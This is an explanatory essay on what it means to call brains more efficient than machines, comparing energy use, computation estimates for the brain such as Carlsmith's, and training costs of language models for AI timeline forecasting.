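# Energy, data and algorithms: what it means to say brains are more efficient than machines, and which kind of efficiency matters for AI timelines

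## What does it mean to call a brain or a machine efficient?

The efficiency of a brain or a machine is how much useful output it produces from a given amount of input, such as energy, data or computation. The human brain is known for being very efficient. It runs on about 20 watts, which is less than a millionth of the power the largest supercomputer draws, according to Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. It also learns from little data. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, leading language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) consume many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more data than a toddler needs to learn to speak.

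People often cite these facts in arguments about AI timelines and takeoff, but they draw opposite conclusions from them. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. Takeoff is how fast AI improves after that.

Some people conclude from the brain's efficiency that AI is far off. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate that an AI well beyond human ability would, on present chips, need between a thousand and a trillion times the power that the United States can generate. They think such an AI is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes people who go further and argue, on similar grounds, that AGI will never happen. Others conclude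 from the same efficiency that much better methods must exist and are yet to be found. The 2019 paper *Making BREAD* treats the brain as proof that intelligence can run on 20 watts, so engineers can look for the principles behind it and copy them.

Coggan has written on both sides of this. In a 2026 paper, Coggan and Chiel repeat the discouraging estimate and also call neurobiology a rich and under-used source of ideas for AI. These positions are consistent, because a large gap is a barrier for anyone who keeps today's methods but an opportunity for anyone who can replace them. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to predict when AGI will arrive. It also matters which gap people mean, since "efficient" covers several different ratios.

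### Output and input

All of these ratios have the same form:

efficiency = output ÷ input, at a fixed level of performance

Efficiency comparisons only make sense at a fixed level of performance. A language model small enough for a phone uses far less electricity per answer than a large one, but calling it efficient is not very useful if half its answers are wrong. So we first fix the task, such as passing a particular exam or translating a page, and then find out which system needs less to do it. The comparison has to state the output, the input and the boundary, meaning what counts toward the input. If any of these is missing, almost any answer is possible.

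An efficiency figure depends on what is counted as output. Stiefel and Coggan calculate that brains are about 9 × 10^8 times more energy-efficient than computers, or 2.7 × 10^13 times after a correction for speed, and the output they use is a simulation of brain tissue. They took the power that a supercomputer used to simulate 10 million mouse neurons in fine detail, scaled it up to a human brain, and compared the result with the 12 watts they assign to the real one. This measures how much energy a chip needs to imitate neurons. They compare the two to a car and an ox, which differ but do the same work when they pull a cart a given distance. But the car does that work without simulating an ox, and a machine might likewise be intelligent without simulating neurons. They argue that equal intelligence requires an equal amount of computation, however the machine is built, and that a less literal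 copy of the brain might save a factor of a thousand at best. That is an assumption, and most of their estimate depends on it.

Some comparisons don't include output. Powell, in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, divides the 50 megawatts of a mid-sized AI data centre by the brain's 20 watts and gets 2.5 million brains. This is a correct ratio of power draws, but it doesn't measure efficiency because it leaves out what the brain and the data centre do with the power. Powell notes that a brain draws nearly the same power asleep as awake, so the ratio would be nearly the same if the brains were all asleep.

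The choice of input also matters, because using less of one input often means using more of another. For example, a learner can go over the same thousand examples repeatedly, which reduces how many examples it needs but increases the computation it uses.

### Counting computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a unit of computation equal to one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total arithmetic in a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the rate, just as litres measure volume and litres per minute measure flow.

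Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 million watts. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing the first number by the second gives about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. This is Frontier's energy efficiency, if we count arithmetic as the useful output. No one can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, so researchers have to estimate it, and they disagree widely.

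Most of the arithmetic in modern AI happens in artificial neural networks. A network is a long calculation with very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, most of which set how strongly one unit affects another. Their nearest counterpart in the brain is the synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on the next, but the likeness is loose. For instance, a living synapse changes its strength over tens of milliseconds, and Chiel and colleagues point out that artificial networks generally ignore this.

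Training is the process that sets the parameters. Agoston (2024), in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*, describes a simple version: the network starts with random weights, receives text with some of the words masked, and has to guess the missing words. Chatbots train mainly on guessing the next word, but the principle is the same. Each guess has an error, a number for how far it was from the right answer. From the error a computer can calculate a slope for every parameter, which is how much the error would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error:

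new value = old value − step size × slope

It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, and people use the finished model to answer new questions. Running the finished model is called inference.

### Running a mind, training it, and finding its design

The remaining issue is the boundary of the comparison, meaning which energy use it counts. A public remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shows why this causes so much trouble. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an interviewer at a summit in India asked him about the electricity that AI needs. He answered that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the earlier evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived.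 He complained, in remarks that Tom's Hardware gives at more length, that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a single question.

Altman has an obvious interest in the matter, but he is right about the boundary. Three processes are involved, each nested inside the next. The innermost is running a trained mind, which means inference for a model and waking thought for a person. The next is training, which for a person means an upbringing. Training requires a design that can learn, so the outermost process is the search for that design. Researchers carry out this search for AI systems, including all their failed experiments, and evolution carried it out for the brain. A fair comparison either compares the same process in brains and machines or adds up all three for both.

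The match is imperfect. People go on learning while they think, so running and training overlap in a brain. The genome also lays down circuits that let animals do complex things with little experience, as The Transmitter's column explains, so some of what a model must learn in training may come to a baby through evolution. OpenAI can also train a model once and spread the resources used over many copies, whereas every person needs a separate upbringing.

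Altman's own preference is to compare running with running, and on that basis he thinks AI has "probably" caught up with people in energy efficiency. His published figure for a ChatGPT query is 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about a minute. So on this figure the machine wins if a person would need more than a minute to produce an answer as good, and loses otherwise. Now count the whole body, which a brain can't do without. *Making BREAD* puts the brain's share of the body's energy at about 20 percent, so the minute shrinks to twelve seconds. The question and the answer are the same, and the result has moved by a factor of five because the boundary moved. (The 0.34 watt-hours is the company's own number from June 2025. It predates GPT-5, and the cost of a query varies with its difficulty.)

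The Transmitter and Altman could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The Transmitter puts the power for a live conversation with a model like ChatGPT at 100 times the brain's or more. But a machine that draws 100 times the power and finishes in a two-hundredth of the time uses half the energy.

With the processes separated, the main senses of efficiency fall into place.

| Sense | Process it belongs to | Unit | Question it bears on |
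|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency: useful work per joule | Mainly running, though it applies to training too | Operations per joule, or joules per completed task | Could the supply or price of electricity hold AI back? |
| Sample efficiency: how few examples a learner needs, given what it already knew | Training | Examples, words or interactions needed to reach a stated performance | Will a shortage of data hold AI back, and can AI learn a new job from little experience? |
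| Algorithmic efficiency: how little computation a method needs, whatever the hardware | Training and running | FLOP needed to reach a stated performance | How much computation does an ability cost, and how fast does the cost fall? |
| Search efficiency: how little trial an optimisation process needs before it finds a good solution | Finding the design, and also training, where gradient descent does the searching | Trials, or FLOP, until a good solution turns up | How hard is it to find a design as good as the brain's? |

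The number in one row of the table can't be used to infer the others. Halving the energy a chip uses per operation doesn't change how many words a model needs to see to learn French. Evolution may have been an inefficient search and still have produced an efficient brain.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* divides efficiency into six parts instead: energy (operations per joule), space (operations per unit of area or volume), speed (the delay on important learned tasks), circuits (the size and number of steps that basic operations need), data (samples or bits needed to learn) and software (how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks). The essay mostly leaves software aside. Energy and data appear unchanged in the table here. Circuits and software both go under algorithmic efficiency, since both concern how much computation a task takes. The table omits space and speed because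 they matter mainly for the physical limits of computing hardware, Cannell's main subject. Cannell's list doesn't include search, which forecasters need to consider because when a new design arrives depends on how long it takes to find.

### Joules against watts

The mistake Altman complained of also appears in scientific journals, usually along with a confusion of units. Agoston's article reports that creating GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. It then contrasts AI's high energy use with a brain that uses "only ~10 W of energy per second". A megawatt-hour is an amount of energy, but a watt is a rate of one joule per second, so "watts per second" divides by time twice. The comparison is also wrong because it sets the energy for an entire training run against the power used by a brain that has already been educated.

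One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so training GPT-3 took about 4.6 × 10^12 joules. Dividing that by 20 watts, the usual figure for the brain's power, gives 2.3 × 10^11 seconds. This is how long one brain could run on the electricity that trained GPT-3, about 7,300 years. The figure is correct but of little use, and because it is a length of time rather than a ratio, it does not show that the brain is 230 billion times more efficient.

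The energy used to train a model should be compared with the energy a brain uses while a person grows up. At a steady 20 watts, a brain uses 1.3 × 10^10 joules, or 3.5 megawatt-hours, in twenty years (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds). GPT-3's training used about 370 times as much. Dividing the training energy in joules by the brain's power in watts gives a figure 630 million times too large, because it leaves out the number of seconds in twenty years. If we count the whole body's energy, as Altman does when he includes food, the ratio falls to about 70.

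Stiefel and Coggan make a milder version of this mistake. Their closing equation gives "energy use" in watts, a unit of power, but this doesn't affect their comparison with US generating capacity, which is also in watts.

Even the figure of 370 compares only inputs. The outputs don't match, because GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any twenty-year-old has read and could do far less. The ratio for a newer model would also be different. Still, it roughly agrees with Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), who write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains use orders of magnitude less energy for learning over a lifetime. Agoston claimed that the brain's consumption is an insignificant fraction of AI's, which might be a fair description of one part in 370 but hardly of one in 70. A trained model can also be copied, so many users can share the energy used to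 train it. If a thousand people share one trained GPT-3, each person's share is 1.3 megawatt-hours, less than half of what a single brain uses in growing up.

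## How much computation does a brain do?

The comparison with GPT-3 used only energy, which people can measure fairly well. Two other comparisons also need a figure for how fast the brain computes. We divide the brain's FLOP/s by its 20 watts to get its operations per joule, and multiply its FLOP/s by the number of seconds in a human upbringing to get its lifetime compute. If the FLOP/s figure is a hundred times too high, both results will be too.

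Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s, so researchers estimate how many a computer would need to do what the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

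Carlsmith compares the question to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only bridge you can study is a steel one. You could work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but you wouldn't know the smallest number that would work, and it would be odd to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to. Similarly, a FLOP/s figure for the brain should be enough to do what the brain does, but a cleverer design might use less.

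### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to work out the cost of modelling the brain's cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends, so the model has to get the signals right and can skip the rest. Most of the signals he budgets for are spikes. A spike is a brief electrical pulse that runs down a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, and at each synapse it can push the voltage of the next neuron up or down. If that voltage gets high enough, the next neuron sends a spike of its own. The cost of modelling the synapses is therefore:

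FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

People have roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith puts the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Some older estimates used a firing rate of 100, but Lennie calculated in 2003 that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

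People disagree most about the last factor. At the low end Carlsmith allows one FLOP per spike. A spike either arrives or doesn't, and if it does, the model only has to add the strength of the synapse to the neuron's voltage. At the high end he allows 100. That covers the 40 FLOP that Sarpeshkar budgeted in 2010 for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for things Carlsmith may have missed. The range is then:

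low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The model also has to compute when each neuron fires, which may take about as much computation as simulating the synapses. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons is as simple as a unit in an artificial network, simulating them all takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. With the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, it takes about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks that is more detail than necessary, and suspects that many computational neuroscientists with a view would agree.

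The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, since no one knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning. Most known learning rules need less than that. In an artificial network, for instance, a step of gradient descent roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, because most of them are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes.

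His total, after rounding, is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The parts all have similar ranges, but this doesn't confirm the answer, because he didn't estimate them independently. He explains that he started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how much an allowance of 10 to 100 times more would cover.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids much of this detail. It takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, finds out what the job costs a machine, and scales up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated it as detecting edges and motion, which in his experience with robot vision took about 100 calculations each time. The retina sends its results down about a million nerve fibres, and he assumed ten detections per second for each:

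10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times heavier than the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

The retina also does things Moravec didn't include, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that real retinas send, and Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but perhaps a million times as many synapses. Depending on the retina model and the scaling factor, estimates for the brain range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

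The newer networks probably use more computation than the retina's job requires. One of them would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate 2,500 retinal cells looking at a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can name what is in ten much larger colour pictures a second with about half that computation. Moravec estimated the computation needed for a useful task, while the newer models imitate the cells that do it, so his figure is probably closer to what we want to know, even if it is incomplete.

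Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see, with image classifiers, but no one knows how much of the visual cortex's work is classifying images. One team recorded 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, and the picture explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

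### An upper limit and a cross-check

The limit method seeks an upper bound on the answer. Erasing one bit releases at least a certain amount of heat, the Landauer limit, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than limits of this kind allow, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. One possible gap is that a digital computer may need many operations to reproduce what the brain's physics does in one. In an analogue circuit, for example, a single wire can add two numbers because the currents in it combine.

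The communication method measures how much information moves around the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how often a computer follows a link between two points in a network. The equivalent in the brain is a spike crossing a synapse. According to Carlsmith, AI Impacts puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS and finds that a few existing computers reach about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for brains, they would perform between 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s.

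The TEPS method isn't very independent of the mechanistic method, although AI Impacts calls it a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation. AI Impacts estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and multiplying these gives exactly its TEPS range. Both methods therefore count spikes at synapses, but Carlsmith assigns each one 1 to 100 FLOP, while the TEPS method assigns nearly 600, based on the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS in existing computers. That ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in computers, and there is no obvious reason why the brain should share it. Carlsmith hasn't vetted the TEPS method and gives it little space.

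Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. People often shorten this to "the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s", but Carlsmith is estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain, not how much the brain does.

### Could a single neuron need a deep network?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from an attempt to imitate one neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of neuron in the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the cell would fire. Accurate prediction took a network with seven layers, or five to eight according to the 2021 journal version.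 When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

This is not a measure of how much computation a neuron performs. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since a much smaller one might do the same job. A more basic problem, which also affects Stiefel and Coggan's estimate, is that imitating a thing can take far more computation than doing its work. Carlsmith's example is that you may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. He also applies the mechanistic method to a computer chip, the V100. It has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs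 at about 10^9 clock cycles a second, so someone who didn't understand it might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high.

Much of the detail in a neuron may likewise contribute nothing useful. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, and very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. Recordings from living brains also suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons. This may be because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one thing, a duplication that a computer wouldn't need.

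Still, nobody knows which details of a neuron don't matter, as we do for a chip because people designed it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a real pyramidal neuron can be trained to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's report, is very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Without such a result, Beniaguev and colleagues' original experiment is a good reason to leave some probability on figures far above 10^17, but not to adopt them as a best guess.

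An estimate can also exceed the range without assuming anything remarkable about neurons. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the model instead had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

### Lower estimates

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues for a much narrower estimate of around 10^14 operations per second, based on 10^14 synapses that each receive about one spike per second. Cannell counts simple low-precision operations because he thinks the brain's work doesn't need floating-point arithmetic. His estimate is within Carlsmith's range and differs mainly in allowing almost nothing for complications at the synapse.

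Steven Byrnes goes lower in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". That is about what an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform. But he is estimating what an AGI would need to run after people, or the AGI itself, had spent a few years making it more efficient. The brain's computation only sets an upper limit on that requirement, which could be much lower.

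A commenter on the post objected that the card reaches its full speed only on dense arithmetic, where nearly every number in a large block is used. Spikes are sparse, since most synapses are silent at any moment, and graphics cards handle sparse work badly. The objection weakens the claim about the graphics card more than it weakens the figure of 10^14. Carlsmith similarly idealises the hardware by assuming that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. That assumption can fail in practice. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the strengths of the synapses, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

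### Enough hardware, but no program

In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range. If that range is right, Fugaku had enough computing power to match a human brain, but it didn't match one because nobody had a program that would make it do so. Carlsmith repeats throughout his report that his figures assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

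The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how large this gap can be. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doesn't think a lack of FLOP/s is the main obstacle.

A FLOP/s estimate can at best show that some program exists that would match the brain on a computer that fast, not that anyone can find it. The first such program people find might need far more computation than the brain's own methods, or less. Carlsmith treats the computation a findable program would need as a separate quantity, which he doesn't estimate.

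In machine learning, people find programs mostly by training them, which takes much more computation than running them. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Forecasters therefore want a figure for the computation needed to train a brain as well as to run one.

### Lifetime compute

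The usual figure takes an upbringing to last 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

With Altman's twenty years, the result is 6 × 10^23, so the age we choose for adulthood hardly matters compared with the choice of FLOP/s.

| Estimate of what matches the brain | FLOP/s | Lifetime compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 10^22 |
| Cannell's estimate, and Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 10^23 |
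| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^30 |

Carlsmith's range alone makes lifetime compute uncertain by a factor of 10,000. That uncertainty carries over to any comparison with the computation used to train current models, and to forecasts based on lifetime compute, such as the one by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra.

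We also can't infer from lifetime compute how much computation a machine would need to learn what a person learns. The inference would hold only if the machine learned as well as a child from the same amount of computation and started with whatever evolution has built into the child's brain.

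## How much more energy do machines use, and can that delay AI?

Only one of the usual energy comparisons, operations per joule, depends on the brain's FLOP/s. We can work out how much energy a person or a model uses to finish a task, or to learn, without knowing anything about the computation inside.

### Operations per joule

Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, Rubin, is a GPU, a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of them, which comes to 2,500 watts per chip if the 100 megawatts cover everything on the site. This is consistent with the anonymous wiki AgentWiki, which gives 1,800 to 2,300 watts for the chip alone.

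The site's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it computes with. With 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, it can reach 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. With 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values but are often precise enough for running a finished model, it can reach 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dividing by 100 million watts gives 1.6 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

A machine's energy efficiency depends a lot on the precision of the numbers it uses. The supercomputer Frontier managed 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on 64-bit numbers. Wccftech lists Rubin at 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip for multiplying tables of 64-bit numbers, which at 2,500 watts is also 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. On these figures, the whole improvement since Frontier comes from using shorter numbers. Short numbers are probably right for comparing machines with brains, since Cannell argues that the brain's work is imprecise.

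The brain's side of the comparison is its assumed FLOP/s divided by 20 watts:

| Assumed FLOP/s for the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Against Rubin with 16-bit numbers | Against Rubin with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 5 × 10^11 | Rubin leads by 3 times | Rubin leads by 40 times |
| 10^14 (Cannell) | 5 × 10^12 | Brain leads by 3 times | Rubin leads by 4 times |
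| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 5 × 10^13 | Brain leads by 30 times | Brain leads by 2.5 times |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 5 × 10^15 | Brain leads by 3,000 times | Brain leads by 250 times |
| 2 × 10^21 (a deep network for every neuron) | 10^20 | Brain leads by 60 million times | Brain leads by 5 million times |

Within Carlsmith's range, the result varies from the machine being clearly more efficient to the brain being thousands of times more efficient. The table somewhat overstates Rubin's efficiency because it uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. The researcher Glenn Lockwood also marks the 4-bit figure as "sparse" in his notes on the chip, meaning that it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

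In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the 10 watts he allowed for the brain. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, his figure for the average computer then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates of what the brain does. He added that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut the 120 years to 63. He wrote that assuming how many operations a brain performs and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

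Rubin chips would need 250 megawatts to perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 1/40,000 of what Krauss claimed eleven years earlier. Only part of that drop comes from technical progress, because the earlier figure of 25 billionths of a joule per operation was an average that included many old and wasteful machines. Sandberg noted that a good graphics card of the time already used about 1/600 as much.

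### What the energy pays for

The table divides the brain's operations by its full 20 watts, but not all of that power goes into computing. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) used anatomical and physiological data from rodents to estimate how energy is used in grey matter, the tissue that holds neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They attributed 47 percent to spikes, 34 percent to the effects of glutamate, the main chemical that excites the next neuron, and 13 percent to maintaining the resting potential, the voltage across a neuron's membrane that keeps it ready to fire.

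Later work changed these shares. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that spikes take only 9 percent of the energy used in grey matter, while transmission at synapses takes 49 percent and the resting potential 20 percent. One likely reason is a 2009 finding, which Sandberg cites, that some mammalian nerve fibres waste much less current when producing spikes than people had assumed. In white matter, the long-distance wiring, 82 percent of the energy goes on upkeep rather than signals.

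Levy and Calvert divided the energy budget by purpose instead. They count combining a neuron's inputs as computation, and carrying the result to other cells through spikes and related processes as communication. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they estimated that long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. The journal version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), raised the ratio to 35. They also calculated that a neuron gets the most information per joule when it has about 2,000 working inputs, close to the number they derive from anatomical data. This suggests that the cortex is economical, given how much energy its cells need to run.

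Chips, like brains, spend most of their energy on communication. Dividing the brain's FLOP/s by 0.2 watts would make the brain look a hundred times more efficient than the table shows, but a fair comparison would then have to leave out the chip's communication energy too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* repeats an estimate by the chip designer William Dally and colleagues that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much.

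At Cannell's figure of 10^14 simple operations per second and 20 femtojoules per operation, the arithmetic would take 2 watts, a tenth of what a brain uses. But if the chip had to fetch one 32-bit synapse strength from memory for every operation, the fetching would take 65,000 watts. A brain doesn't need to fetch synapse strengths, because each one is a physical property of the synapse that uses it.

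Engineers get round the problem by using each number many times once they have fetched it. A Rubin chip can read 22 terabytes per second from memory, or 1.1 × 10^13 numbers of 16 bits, and can perform 4 × 10^15 FLOP in that second. To run at full speed, it has to use each number about 180 times, with a multiplication and an addition each time. Companies manage this by answering many users at once, so that the chip can apply each parameter it reads to every conversation in the batch. This works well for a popular chatbot but badly for a robot that has to run a single mind on its own chip.

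The brain also saves energy by being slow. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey. Neurons would send the most information if they fired about 250 times a second, but the most information per unit of energy if they fired fewer than 10 times a second. He says they actually average about 4, which is higher than the 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith uses and more than Lennie's energy calculation allows. Engineers usually make the opposite choice and use more energy to make machines faster, a benefit that joules per operation doesn't measure.

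### Joules per finished task

Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query is about 1,200 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in a minute. A person who knows the capital of France can name it in two seconds, using 40 joules of brain energy, a thirtieth of what the machine uses. If summarizing a long document takes a person half an hour, their brain uses 36,000 joules. The machine uses a thirtieth of that, or somewhat more if its answer is long.

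The result also depends on which of the person's joules we count. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-imaging studies of glucose use and blood flow and concluded that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy when concentrating on a task than at rest. That is one extra watt, so if we count only the extra energy, 1,200 joules cover twenty minutes of work rather than one minute. The extra watt is the right figure for deciding whether you would save energy by answering an email yourself, because your brain will use the other 20 watts whatever you do. To measure the energy needed to keep a mind available for work, we have to count all 20 watts, or about 100 for the whole body. The same issue arises with machines, because an idle chip still draws power.

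Altman did not explain how OpenAI measured his figure, and much higher ones are in circulation. In The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026), the interviewer, citing an earlier interview with Bill Gates, asked whether one query uses as much energy as one and a half iPhone charges. Altman replied that it was nowhere near that. A phone battery holds roughly 13 watt-hours, so the claim amounts to about 20 watt-hours, which is about 60 times Altman's figure and about what a brain uses in an hour. If the claim were true, people would use less energy than ChatGPT on most questions they can answer quickly, but ChatGPT would still use less on a job that takes a person an afternoon.

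Altman's quoted words show that he wanted to compare a trained model with a trained person. The newspaper's first sentence is misleading because it says he thought it fair to compare a ChatGPT query with everything a person has consumed in twenty years. If we use his own figure and count only the brain's energy, his conclusion that AI has "probably" caught up in energy efficiency is reasonable for long answers but wrong for short ones.

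Sandberg gives the more extreme example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and may take a person an hour. He thinks the person is slow because they have to sort one item at a time with general-purpose thought, when a small circuit built for the job would be enough, and not because neurons are poor at sorting. He infers that an AI might need far less energy than a brain for the same mental work, since it could carry out the high-level steps directly without reproducing billions of neural firings.

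That is a good reason to reject arguments that AI must use as much energy as a brain, or as a simulation of one, but it isn't evidence that AI will use less. Sandberg expected that AI might run on "very compressed and fast" processes, though he added that we can't know the minimum energy it needs until we understand intelligence. Today's leading models have enormous numbers of parameters and don't look very compressed.

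### The energy to train

A brain running at 20 watts uses 5.3 megawatt-hours in thirty years. Estimates for large training runs are less reliable, because developers seldom publish their energy use. According to a widely shared post reprinted in The Indian Express, training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 50 gigawatt-hours. The post compares this with the energy in the food one person eats in twenty years, about 17 megawatt-hours, which makes the training run equivalent to about 3,000 people. The arithmetic is correct, but the post gives no source for the 50 gigawatt-hours.

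For a newer run we can make a rough estimate from the size of the site. If a company devotes Nvidia's 100-megawatt site to one training run for 100 days, the run uses 240 gigawatt-hours:

100 megawatts × 24 hours × 100 days = 240,000 megawatt-hours

This is as much energy as about 46,000 human brains use in their first thirty years. The GPT-4 figure is equivalent to 9,500 brains. Counting the energy used by the whole body divides both numbers by five. Machines therefore do worst in training, which takes thousands or tens of thousands of times as much energy as a person uses in thirty years, even though chips use at most moderately more energy per operation on the middle estimates of the brain's FLOP/s.

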